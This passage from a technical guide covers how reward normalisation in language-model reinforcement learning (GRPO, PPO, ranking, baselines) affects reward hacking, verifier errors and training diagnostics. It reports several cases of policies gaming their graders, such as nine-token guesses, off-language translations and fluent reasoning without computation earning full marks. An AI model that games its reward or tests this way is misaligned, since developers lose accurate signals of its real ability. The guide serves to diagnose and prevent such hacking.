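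Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, using scores from a learned reward model. After one pass through the data, a language-model judge compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below adjust for length.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
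| Clip to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Rescale by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The two treatments that use a running mean failed completely. Both adjust to the policy's recent scores, so the policy can always gain by scoring higher. PAR's reference responses stay fixed. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, PAR's win rate held steady, while that of min-max scaling declined.

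PAR helped less under GRPO than under PPO. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on raw scores, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as the reward kept rising. With PAR, the win rate also fell as the reward rose, but it ended near 62%. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on raw scores gave a slightly higher final win rate than PAR, 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps largely by stabilising PPO's critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

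GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also undoes PAR's levelling off of high rewards. Suppose two responses score 6 and 8 points above a single reference. PAR turns these into 0.9975 and 0.9997, a difference too small to matter. In a group of two, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into -1 and +1. A developer who wants to keep the levelling off should therefore subtract the mean but not divide by the standard deviation.

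Even under PPO, the cap mostly delays the problem. Fu and colleagues report that it improves a run's best checkpoint only a little. The main benefit is that the run keeps producing good checkpoints for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops.

### A raised baseline

An exploit also changes the advantages of the other responses in its group. Suppose a group of eight has four correct responses that score 1, three wrong ones that score 0, and an exploit that scores 10. The mean is 1.75, so each correct response gets an advantage of -0.75. If the checker gave the exploit 0, each correct response would get +0.50.

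When the trainer only subtracts the mean, the extra downward push on the other responses cancels over many samples and adds only noise, because the exploit's score doesn't depend on the response it is compared with. The bias in the update comes from the exploit's own large reward. Dividing by the standard deviation does lasting harm, because the exploit inflates the divisor. In this group, the gap between a correct and a wrong response shrinks from 2 to 0.32.

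The distortion changes as the exploit spreads. If $h$ of the $G$ responses use an exploit that scores $a$ and the rest score $b$, then after mean subtraction

$$A_{\text{exploit}} = (a-b)\Big(1-\frac{h}{G}\Big),\qquad A_{\text{other}} = -(a-b)\,\frac{h}{G}$$

With $a=1$, $b=0$ and groups of eight, a single response that uses the exploit gets an advantage of +0.875, and the others get -0.125 each. When seven responses use it, they get +0.125 each and the one honest response gets -0.875. When all eight use it, every advantage is zero, but only because no honest response remains to compare with.

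Correcting the scores late has the same difficulty. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how to spend a limited budget on a stronger checker that re-examines responses the ordinary checker passed. Lowering the scores of all $h$ exploits in a group of $G$ responses from $a$ to $c$ lowers each exploit's advantage by $(a-c)(1-h/G)$. In a group of eight, the factor $1-h/G$ is 7/8 for a lone exploit, 1/8 for seven exploits, and zero for eight. If the other responses score $b$, setting $c=b$ only removes the exploits' advantage, while setting $c=2b-a$ exactly reverses it. For example, if exploits scored 1 and the other responses scored 0, reversing the advantage requires giving the exploits -1.

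### STAR-GRPO

A trainer that suspects a response could multiply its advantage by a small weight $w$. This leaves the raised baseline in place, and the baseline now does bias the update. Suppose a share $x$ of the policy's responses are exploits that score $M$ more than honest ones. With a leave-one-out baseline, an exploit's average advantage is $M(1-x)$ and an honest response's is $-Mx$, a difference of $M$. After the weighting, the difference is

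$$M\big[w(1-x)+x\big]$$

Even if $w$ is zero, a share $x$ of the original incentive remains, because the exploits still raise the baseline and honest responses score below it. If exploits make up a fifth of responses, ignoring all of them leaves a fifth of the incentive to produce them.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, therefore apply the weight before computing the baseline:

1. Score each response in two ways, with the training score and a second assessment.
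2. Convert any unusually large excess of the training score over the second assessment into a reliability between 0 and 1.
3. Estimate the group's centre with the reliabilities as weights, using a method that limits the influence of extreme scores. Use one measure of spread for the whole batch.
4. Scale each advantage by the response's own reliability and by the average reliability of its group, so that a group of doubtful responses produces a small update.

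The table shows a group of three honest responses with equal scores and one high-scoring exploit whose reliability is 0.01.

| Method | Each honest response | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | -0.58 | +1.73 |
| GRPO, then multiply by reliability | -0.58 | +0.02 |
| Reliability also weights the mean and standard deviation | -0.06 | +0.17 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.003 in size | at most 0.01 in size |

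Tian and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In one, the policy and the reward model used different vocabularies, and an interface passed the policy's token numbers to the reward model without translating them, so the reward model read different text from what the policy had written. GRPO raised the score from -1.9 to 9.6, and by step 235 the average response had reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. With STAR-GRPO, the score of the properly translated text rose from 3.1 to 4.9.

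This result is weak evidence about the effect of the weighting, because STAR-GRPO's training reward in this setting was the score of the translated text. Average reliability stayed above 0.98, so the weights barely changed most updates. Most of the improvement probably came from switching to the right score.

The other setting is a better test because both methods optimised the same score. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against a list of criteria. STAR-GRPO also set the reliabilities using a second judge, which scored the answers without the list. A third judge, not used in training, evaluated the results.

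| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Credited criteria that the independent judge rejected | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The independent score rose while the training score fell slightly, as expected if reward hacking decreased, but the two judges' scores still differ by 0.23. The comparison also lacks a run that simply averages the training judge's score with the second judge's, so it doesn't show that reliability weights are the best way to use the second judge. And if an exploit inflates both assessments equally, the difference between them can't be used to detect it, as Tian and colleagues prove.

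### Random errors and repeatable ones

Many checker errors do no lasting harm. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong responses and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones. A correct response then scores $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one $\rho^+$. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains, the baseline removes the part they share and leaves a signal proportional to

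$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

With 30% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, $J$ is 0.5, so the signal has half its full strength but still favours correct responses. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that under GRPO the gap between the expected advantages of correct and wrong responses is $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The sign of $J$ sets the direction of training, and its size affects only the speed. When they added artificial errors to the scores of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to write Python, accuracy on held-out problems rose if $J$ was positive and fell if it was negative.

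This assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of passing. Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct programs, 5% of ordinary wrong ones, and every wrong program that uses a certain trick. The trick passes more often than a correct program does, so training favours it once the policy starts sampling it. If the trick is rare, $J$ is still about 0.85, because $J$ averages over all wrong responses and can hide a high acceptance rate for one kind.

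If correct responses and exploits both pass every time, the score doesn't favour either. Sinha and colleagues' equation for a policy with one parameter per outcome shows what happens then. With $p_E$ for the probability of the exploit, $p_C$ for that of the correct response, and $p$ for their sum,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_E}{p_C} = (1-p)(p_E-p_C)$$

Whichever is already more common pulls further ahead. In a language model, different responses share parameters, so the outcome also depends on what else each update changes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the general condition. Let $s_C$, $s_E$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probability of producing a correct response, an exploit and a rejected response, and let $q$ be the exploits' share of accepted responses. That share grows when

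$$(s_E-s_C)\cdot(s_C-s_N)+q\,\|s_E-s_C\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if moving from rejected responses towards correct ones moves the policy even more towards exploits. The second grows with $q$ if the gradients stay the same, so exploits can reinforce their own spread. For the one-parameter policy, the condition reduces to $q>1/2$, which agrees with the equation above.

Ordinary weaknesses in test suites may not trigger this process. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), training on naturally weak tests did not make false passes more common on average. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the developers could have identified in advance.

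### Correct answers reached by guessing

A grader that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a policy that reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random is right 32.5% of the time, and only 31% of its correct answers come from reasoning. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO amplifies the reward for lucky guesses when correct answers are rare, since a lone correct response in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87.

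A lucky guess is also a false acceptance, but on average the negative advantages of failed guesses cancel its effect. A guess among four options fails three times in four. With right-or-wrong scores, the approach that succeeds more often always has the higher expected advantage, under both GRPO and mean subtraction. Guessing is therefore the better strategy only when the policy's attempts at reasoning succeed less than 25% of the time. In that case the score itself favours guessing, and no choice of baseline or divisor changes that.

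Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every correct response the same advantage $c$ and every wrong one $-c\,n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses in the group. Only the magnitude for correct responses is independent of the mix of correct and wrong responses, although they describe both magnitudes that way. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, the wrong one gets $-15c$. SignBalance in effect divides the centred score by the group's failure rate, whereas MaxRL divides it by the success rate. In groups of 16, a gain on a prompt with a 95% success rate counts about ten times as much as a gain on one with a 5% rate. SignBalance protects against false acceptances on hard prompts but amplifies false rejections on easy ones.

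A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 36.6 across eight benchmarks with SignBalance, 36.3 with DAPO and 34.2 with GRPO. The largest gain over GRPO was 6.3 points on a set of SAT questions. All scores on that set are multiples of 1/64, so the gain is probably four questions. On a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance raised the average by 1.0 point.

Guessing is a doubtful explanation for the gains, because the models trained on MATH problems, where guessing seldom works. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of these problems as having a small set of possible answers, but their estimates of guessing success average about 1.5% over the whole set. They also write that picking at random from the ten most common answers scores 20.6%. That must be the share of problems the ten answers cover together, and a random pick would score a tenth of it. The different weighting of easy and hard prompts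 could equally explain the gains.

### When the order is wrong

Ranking protects against scores of the wrong size but not against scores in the wrong order. Suppose a reward model scores the bad response A at 0.96 and the good response D at 0.95, with B and C unchanged. Mean subtraction gives A +0.215 and D +0.205, so this small mistake has a small effect, but ranking gives A +2 and D +0.67, so the bad response gets about three times the reward of the good one.

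*GRRM* provides evidence from machine translation, where a reward model has to order several plausible translations. One test paired an expert's translation with a weaker model's for Chinese and English sentences containing idioms, slang and specialist terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the expert's translation first in 51% of pairs when it scored each translation separately, and in 89% when it read both together. Separate scoring often gave both translations the maximum score, and ties counted as errors, which explains part of the difference.

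*GRRM* then used several reward models to train the same 7-billion-parameter translation model. Another language model rated translations from English into seven languages.

| Reward | Judge's rating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.7 |
| BLEURT, an automatic translation metric | 82.0 |
| Reward model trained on pairs, scoring one translation at a time | 64.9 |
| Reward model that reasons about one translation at a time | 8.2 |
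| Reward model that ranks the group together | 83.9 |

Two of the three learned reward models scored each translation separately, and with both of them the policy learned to answer in English when the task called for another language. All three reward models had been trained only on Chinese and English, so these two may have scored fluent English as acceptable.

A standard accuracy test would have missed much of this. On human ratings of English-to-German translations, the reward model trained on pairs chose the right order 58.1% of the time, and the one that ranked groups did so 60.8% of the time. For Russian, the figures were 66.1% and 66.4%. Those tests used the outputs of ordinary translation systems, which presumably included few answers in the wrong language. The outcome of training depended instead on how the reward models ranked the responses the policy discovered during training.

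A developer can also try to identify advantages that point the wrong way. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign. They calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse each sign. If $h_i$ is the vector of features that this layer reads for response $i$, and $\bar{h}$ is the group's average, the smallest such change is

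$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\|h_i-\bar{h}\|}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_i$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how cautious training is. On summarisation and instruction following, it beat mean-only GRPO and several other defences in most settings, as measured by a separate reward model that stood in for human judgment.

The measure can miss exploits. With a final layer whose weights are $v$, the advantage is $v\cdot(h_i-\bar{h})$, so $\Delta_i$ equals the length of $v$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between $v$ and $h_i-\bar{h}$. It therefore depends on the direction of $h_i-\bar{h}$ but not on its length. An exploit that differs from its group in exactly the direction of $v$ gets the highest possible reliability, however extreme its score.

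### An accurate metric that is too easy

Training can also go wrong when every metric measures exactly what it should. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, rewarded mathematics answers with 1 for being correct and 1 for being shorter than 200 tokens. Their theory compares a shortcut that is always short with a careful method that is correct more often. Let $\eta$ be the chance that either approach earns both rewards, and $\rho$ the chance that the careful method is correct when it doesn't earn both. The shortcut earns $1+\eta$ on average and the careful method $2\eta+(1-\eta)\rho$, so the shortcut leads by

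$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

This is positive unless the careful method always succeeds or the two rewards always occur together. By the theorem, GRPO converges to the shortcut from any starting point. The shortcut has the higher average reward, so this convergence isn't a distortion by GRPO.

The results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model were:

| Reward | Solved within four attempts | Average length |
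|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 tokens |
| Sum of both, GRPO | 22.0% | 9 tokens |
| Sum of both, mean-only GRPO | 21.2% | 9 tokens |
| Each metric normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 tokens |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for brevity | 21.3% | 9 tokens |
| Reward only if both correct and short | 21.9% | 9 tokens |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 175 tokens |

In the middle five rows, the policy stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposed separate normalisation as a defence against reward hacking, because GRPO otherwise favours the metric with the larger variance. This can prevent one metric from dominating through its scale, but here both metrics had the same scale and one was easier.

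Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG) pays for brevity only when the answer is correct:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}}\cdot\frac{1+\lambda R_{\text{short}}}{1+\lambda}$$

Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and prove that any positive value leads to the careful method, assuming that the shortcut and the careful method earn both rewards equally often. Their own results suggest that a large $\lambda$ could instead favour the shortcut. As $\lambda$ grows, TAG approaches a reward for answers that are both correct and short, which collapsed in the experiment. A nine-token guess is always short and was right about a fifth of the time, so it can earn both rewards more often than careful reasoning does.

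TAG also has a procedure for choosing the primary metric. It trains a separate copy of the policy on each metric for 300 steps and picks the metric whose copy moved least from the starting model. The procedure chose correctness in every experiment, and brevity and the other secondary metrics moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. But small movement isn't evidence that a metric is right. A broken checker that rejected every response would produce no updates, so the procedure would choose it. A developer who knows which metric matters should specify it.

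### Whether comparison prevents reward hacking

Some researchers recommend relative rewards as protection against reward hacking, and others blame them for it. Both have evidence, but for different errors.

The case for ranked and baseline-subtracted rewards rests mostly on examples where the reward model's scores grow too large. Fu and colleagues' capped comparisons kept PPO from driving scores to extremes, and Zhu and colleagues' ranks held up better than GRPO with small reward models. In these cases the reward model still scores good responses higher over much of its range but fails when training pushes its scores too high, so discarding or compressing large differences removes some of the incentive to push them that far.

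Reward shaping can do harm when it enlarges differences that are too small to mean anything. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generation. Reward models give similar images nearly equal scores, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the remaining differences until the policy exploits them. Bonuses in groups where every attempt failed cause trouble in the same way. Ranks also enlarge small differences, yet *Pref-GRPO* recommends a kind of ranking. A preference model compares the images in pairs, and each image's reward is its win rate. Any benefit must therefore come mainly from better judgments, as in the translation experiments.

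Neither argument applies to an exploit that scores about the same as a good response. Moya and colleagues prove that, if the checker accepts every correct response, the complete record of prompts, responses and scores would be the same whichever of the accepted responses were wrong. Baselines, divisors and rankings use only that record, so they can't identify the wrong responses. In their language-model experiment, the checker accepted more responses as training went on, while fewer responses were correct. The trend reversed only when they checked whether some of the accepted responses were actually correct and used those labels to correct the update.

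## Testing a reward transformation before and during training

A reward transformation is arithmetic on a list of numbers, so a developer can apply it to saved scores and check the effects before any training.

### Replaying saved scores

The test needs a few dozen prompts with several scored responses each, from an earlier run or from the starting model.

1. List every component of each response's score separately.
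2. Compute the advantages with the group mean subtracted, then with the transformation under test.
3. Mark every response whose advantage changes sign.
4. Add up the absolute advantages for each prompt and divide by the batch total. Mark every prompt whose share changes.

Suppose a program's score is the share of tests it passes, plus 0.02 if it includes a comment explaining what it does. The table covers three prompts with four responses each.

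| Response | Tests passed | Bonus | Mean subtracted | Also divided by group's standard deviation | Also divided by batch's standard deviation | Ranks, from +2 to -2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.40 | 0 | -0.225 | -0.99 | -0.52 | -2.00 |
| 1b | 0.50 | 0 | -0.125 | -0.55 | -0.29 | -0.67 |
| 1c | 0.60 | 0 | -0.025 | -0.11 | -0.06 | +0.67 |
| 1d | 1.00 | 0 | +0.375 | +1.65 | +0.86 | +2.00 |
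| 2a, 2b, 2c | 0 | 0 | -0.005 | -0.58 | -0.01 | -0.67 |
| 2d | 0 | 0.02 | +0.015 | +1.73 | +0.03 | +2.00 |
| 3a | 1.00 | 0 | +0.235 | +0.55 | +0.54 | -0.67 |
| 3b, 3c | 1.00 | 0.02 | +0.255 | +0.59 | +0.59 | +1.33 |
| 3d | 0 | 0.02 | -0.745 | -1.73 | -1.72 | -2.00 |

Ranking changes the sign for two responses. Response 1c becomes positive, like response C in the earlier group of four. Response 3a becomes negative, which is harder to defend. It passes every test, but ranking discourages it because two other correct programs have the comment and it doesn't.

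The prompts' shares of the total weight are:

| Prompt | Mean subtracted, or batch division | Group division | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | 1% | 34% | 27% |
| 3 | 66% | 34% | 36% |

No response to prompt 2 passes a test, so with group division a third of the weight goes to teaching the policy to write comments. These shares are only a rough guide to the update, because some responses have larger gradients than others. The replay is worth repeating with scores from a late checkpoint, when more groups are nearly tied.

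### Changing the scores on purpose

The next test is to multiply one reward component by ten and see which advantages or ranks change. With a bonus of 0.2 instead of 0.02, response 2d's advantage rises from +0.015 to +0.15 under mean subtraction but stays at +1.73 under group division. No ranks change. On prompt 3, 3a's advantage under group division falls from +0.55 to +0.24. Group division cancels the coefficient only where the task scores are tied, as in the dark-room runs.

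Adding 1 to every score leaves all four sets of advantages unchanged, so they can't be used to tell a good batch from a bad one. The advantages do change under methods that divide by the mean score, such as MaxRL. There, a lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of 7 when the scores are 0 and 1, but 0.78 when they are 1 and 2.

When advantages are divided by the batch's standard deviation, adding 1 to the scores for prompt 1 alone shrinks every advantage in the batch by 40%, because the standard deviation of the raw scores rises from 0.43 to 0.72. The score differences within each prompt remain the same. This is a problem with reward models because their scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Computing the batch's standard deviation after subtracting the group means avoids the problem.

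### A policy small enough to solve

A replay shows the effect of only one update. To see the effect of many, a developer can train a toy policy that has one adjustable number for each of a few answers. With four answers and groups of eight, there are only 165 possible groups, so a short program can list them all and compute the expected update exactly.

Some of the end points are known in advance, which makes them a test of the code. Suppose three answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the ordinary KL penalty has strength $\beta=0.2$. With a leave-one-out baseline, training should end at probabilities proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. Subtracting the group mean multiplies the reward term by $(G-1)/G$ but leaves the penalty alone, so the end point becomes

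$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

| Advantage | Scores 0.2 | Scores 0.5 | Scores 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out baseline, any group size | 7.8% | 34.8% | 57.4% |
| Group mean subtracted, groups of 8 | 9.6% | 35.5% | 55.0% |
| Group mean subtracted, groups of 2 | 17.1% | 36.3% | 46.6% |
| GRPO's advantages, groups of 2 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 98.7% |

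If the toy run doesn't reproduce the first three rows, the code has a bug. In the last row, group division has again discarded the size of the gaps. The developer can then give one answer a random score and rerun the test from several starting points, because GRPO's preferred answer can depend on which answer is already common. For rewards that depend on the group, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts the end point.

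### Testing the score with written examples

Saved responses contain only the exploits that some model has already tried. *HERALD* (2026), which studies rewards for agents that search and cite sources, treats the reward as a program and tests it with adversarial pairs. Such a test can pair a good response with a copy that breaks one rule and check that the original scores higher. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar suite, which caught three exploits in the paper's draft reward before training began. In one of them, fluent reasoning that contained no computation earned full marks.

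Such a test proves that a loophole exists, but it doesn't show that a policy will soon find it. Only 18 of the 58,368 trajectories in *HERALD*'s training data triggered the check under study.

### What the training library actually does

The transformation a developer has tested may differ from the one in the training code. In TRL, a widely used training library, the `scale_rewards` option sets the divisor. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, the default is "group", which divides by the group's standard deviation. The quick-start example supplies only a model, a reward function and a dataset, so it keeps this default. Anyone who copies it with right-or-wrong scores trains on roughly the arcsine objective instead of the average success rate, without choosing to.

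By default, TRL also sets the KL penalty to zero and adds multiple rewards together before normalising them. Setting `multi_objective_aggregation` to "normalize_then_sum" makes it normalise each reward before adding them, which is the GDPO method.

A recipe for a named method can also be incomplete. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives settings for reproducing published methods, but its example for Dr. GRPO changes the loss without mentioning `scale_rewards`, so a run that copied it would keep the division that Dr. GRPO's developers wanted to remove. ByteDance's library verl also applies the division by default, and its *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page lists three settings to change for Dr. GRPO.

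The same name can also refer to different calculations. The *grpo series* page for inclusionAI's AReaL library uses "GRPO" for a configuration with the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. According to Swift's *REINFORCE++* page, the "batch" setting divides by the spread of the raw scores under one advantage estimator and by the spread of the centred scores under another. On the three prompts above, those divisors are 0.43 and 0.28, so the second estimator gives advantages 1.5 times as large.

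| Library | Setting | Default | Value for subtracting the group mean only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | `scale_rewards` | "group" | "none" |
| verl | `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` | True | False |
| Swift | `scale_rewards` | group | none |
| AReaL | `mean_level` and `std_level` | batch and batch, for GRPO | group and null |

The surest check is to pass one group with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 through the training code and print the advantages.

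| Calculation | Success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean subtracted | +0.75 | -0.25 |
| Leave-one-out baseline | +1.00 | -0.33 |
| Group division, variance averaged over $G$ | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| Group division, variance averaged over $G-1$ | +1.50 | -0.50 |
| Ranks from +2 to -2, ties averaged | +2.00 | -0.67 |

verl's GRPO code uses the $G-1$ version. It also treats a group with only one response as having a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that response's raw score becomes its advantage. If timeouts or filters leave a prompt with a single response, any positive score will make that response more likely, however poor it is.

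### What to log

During training, the average shaped reward can't be used to measure progress, because centred rewards sum to zero in every group whether the policy is improving or getting worse. Their size under GRPO is not much more informative. The mean square of the advantages is 1 in a group whose rewards differ and 0 in a group whose rewards are all equal, so its batch average is just the share of groups whose rewards differ.

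The loss can mislead as well. At the first update after sampling, every probability ratio is 1. If the trainer averages over all tokens and has no KL penalty, the loss is then minus the average advantage, weighted by length. With one correct answer of 200 tokens, one wrong answer of 600, and advantages of +1 and -1, it is

$$-\frac{200-600}{800}=+0.5$$

which reflects only that the wrong answer was longer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, adds that a KL term can keep the loss moving when every advantage is zero.

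More useful quantities are:

- the raw score before any shaping, with the average, best and worst in each group, because the average can rise while the best stays flat;
- each component's share of the spread within groups;
- the share of silent groups, split into all correct and all wrong, and the share of tied pairs in the other groups;
- the number of distinct answers per group;
- an evaluation that uses neither the training prompts nor the training grader.

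For a component $c_k$ of the total reward $R$, the share of the spread within a group is

$$\text{share}_k=\frac{\text{Cov}(c_k,R)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

The shares add up to 1, though one can be negative. In the three-prompt example, the bonus accounts for 0%, 100% and -0.6% of the spread, or 33% on average. Pooling the variances of the three groups before dividing gives about -0.5%, which hides the group where the bonus accounts for all of the spread. The average is relevant when the trainer divides by each group's standard deviation, and the pooled figure is relevant when it only subtracts the mean.

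TRL's `reward_std` can miss silent groups because it covers the whole batch. If the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, it reads 0.5 although every group is silent. The metric to watch is `frac_reward_zero_std`. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) recommends a similar count, which uses only scores the trainer already has. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) counts advantages smaller than 0.1, but after group division this misses near-ties such as prompt 2, where the smallest advantage is 0.58. To catch near-ties, the spread of the raw scores has to be logged before the division.

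No single share of silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, separates healthy runs from failing ones. In *EP-GRPO* (2026), a GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight had no reward spread in 53.6% of its early steps and 61.8% of its late ones. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) found almost no silent groups early in training and a growing share later. Verma nearly stopped a run on competition mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model because 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps. Stopping would have been right for an earlier run, which scored exactly zero for all 156 steps. Sampling a few groups before training would have shown that the model never solved the task.

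The independent evaluation has to be large enough to detect a change. In Verma's comparison, the methods ranked differently on 500 samples than on 36. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500.

Saving every response with its component scores, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* did, lets anyone trace a suspicious number to the text behind it. That project also set its stopping conditions before training, including a collapse in entropy, responses more than twice their original length, and any component reaching its maximum early. Wang's early-warning rule for the prediction bonus combined similar signals.

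### Reward variance as a diagnostic

Entropy, a common measure of diversity, can miss a failure in which a policy's reasoning varies from sample to sample but hardly depends on the prompt. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found this failure, which it calls template collapse, in agents trained on puzzles, navigation and mathematics. Its test computes the probability of a piece of reasoning under each prompt in the batch and checks whether the prompt that produced the reasoning gives it the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that doesn't depend on the prompt would pass 1.6% of the time. Across runs, a continuous version of this measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final success, while the correlations for entropy were between -0.11 and -0.14.

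They trace the failure to groups with little spread in their scores. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the part of a prompt's update that comes from rewards satisfies

$$\|g\|\le C\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(R)}$$

where $C$ is the root-mean-square length of the responses' gradients. The KL penalty and any entropy bonus don't shrink with the spread, so they dominate the update when the scores are close. Group division removes the square root from the bound, so low variance no longer guarantees a small update.

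To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban four times. They ranked the prompts at each step by reward variance and trained on a different quarter in each run. Success was 21.1% and 19.5% for the two quarters with the most variance, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the two with the least. The reasoning also depended steadily less on the prompt from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. This supports using variance as a diagnostic, although the bottom two quarters contained mostly groups whose rewards barely varied, which could hardly have taught the policy much in any case.

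Their remedy, SNR-Aware Filtering, ranks the prompts in each batch by variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. In the three-prompt example, it would keep prompts 3 and 1 and drop prompt 2, where only the bonus varied. With right-or-wrong scores, it mainly removes silent groups. If a batch contained one group of eight for each possible number of successes, a filter set to 90% would drop both silent groups and either the group with one success or the group with one failure.

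Filtering raised PPO's average best score across four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. With GRPO, it raised scores on three tasks by 1.2 to 9.0 points and lowered the score on the fourth by 3.0 points. Those changes average 2.4 points, although the paper reports 3.7. With Dr. GRPO, the average gain was 0.8 points. Training steps also became 26% to 41% faster because fewer responses were used in each update.

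Reward variance is a poor guide for filtering when much of it comes from luck. In FrozenLake, a navigation game in which moves can slip at random, filtering had a clear advantage at 0% to 50% randomness but none at 80% to 100%. A developer can estimate how much of the variance is luck by repeating the same actions several times and measuring how much the score changes.

Wang and colleagues also suggest a check before filtering, which is to divide the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by the mean variance. The ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in one where it lowered success by 5 points. A higher ratio may therefore favour filtering, but three settings are too few to set a threshold.

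Another approach filters the responses to each prompt. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) generate many responses and train on the subset whose rewards have the greatest variance, which always consists of some of the highest-scoring and some of the lowest-scoring responses. Their method reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast as GRPO did. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on Sokoban, a filter of this kind reached 16.8% success, compared with 12.9% without filtering and 23.6% when filtering whole prompts.

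Selecting which responses to train on also transforms the reward, so it belongs in the replay. If two of 16 responses are correct, GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one -0.38. Computing advantages from only the two correct responses and two of the wrong ones changes these values to +1 and -1.

### From symptom to cause

When a run goes wrong, the most informative test changes one setting and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the symptom appeared. Removing the divisor from a dark-room run that had already collapsed didn't make it recover, so a test that starts too late can wrongly rule out the setting that caused the problem. The comparison should use the raw score and the independent evaluation, preferably over several seeds.

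Removing the division by the standard deviation can cause new problems. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes training with occasional audits, in which a stricter check penalized responses that failed it. Without this division, auditing 2% of responses with a large penalty produced advantages as low as -28.7, compared with -1.3 without audits, and a few penalized samples dominated each update. Capping the advantages tests for this problem, and NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* page lists options for doing so.

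| Symptom | Likely cause | Single change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score stays at zero and every group is all wrong | The policy never solves the task | Use easier prompts |
| Progress stops as all-correct groups become common | The policy has mastered the prompts | Replace solved prompts with harder ones |
| A bonus reaches its maximum while task success falls | Group division enlarges the bonus in tied groups | Remove the divisor and keep the bonus |
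| Correct answers get negative advantages in groups that contain wrong ones | A small bonus decides the ranks | Rank on the task score alone |
| A few responses supply most of the squared advantage | Rare extreme scores with no divisor | Cap the advantages |
| Forecasts approach 0% or 100% while accuracy stays level | Group division distorts the scoring rule | Use a batch divisor |
| Answers lose variety despite a diversity bonus | The group mean cancels part of the bonus | Use a baseline from outside the group |
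| Average score rises but the best score doesn't | The objective rewards reliability | Give extra weight to the highest scores |
| Entropy is steady but reasoning is the same for every prompt | Groups have too little spread in their scores | Filter prompts by reward variance |
| Training score rises while the independent evaluation falls | The policy exploits the grader | Regrade saved training responses with the independent grader |
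| Format errors appear in evaluation but not in training | The two format their prompts differently | Evaluate with the training format |
| Responses get longer while accuracy stays level | The way the loss averages over tokens | Change only that averaging |

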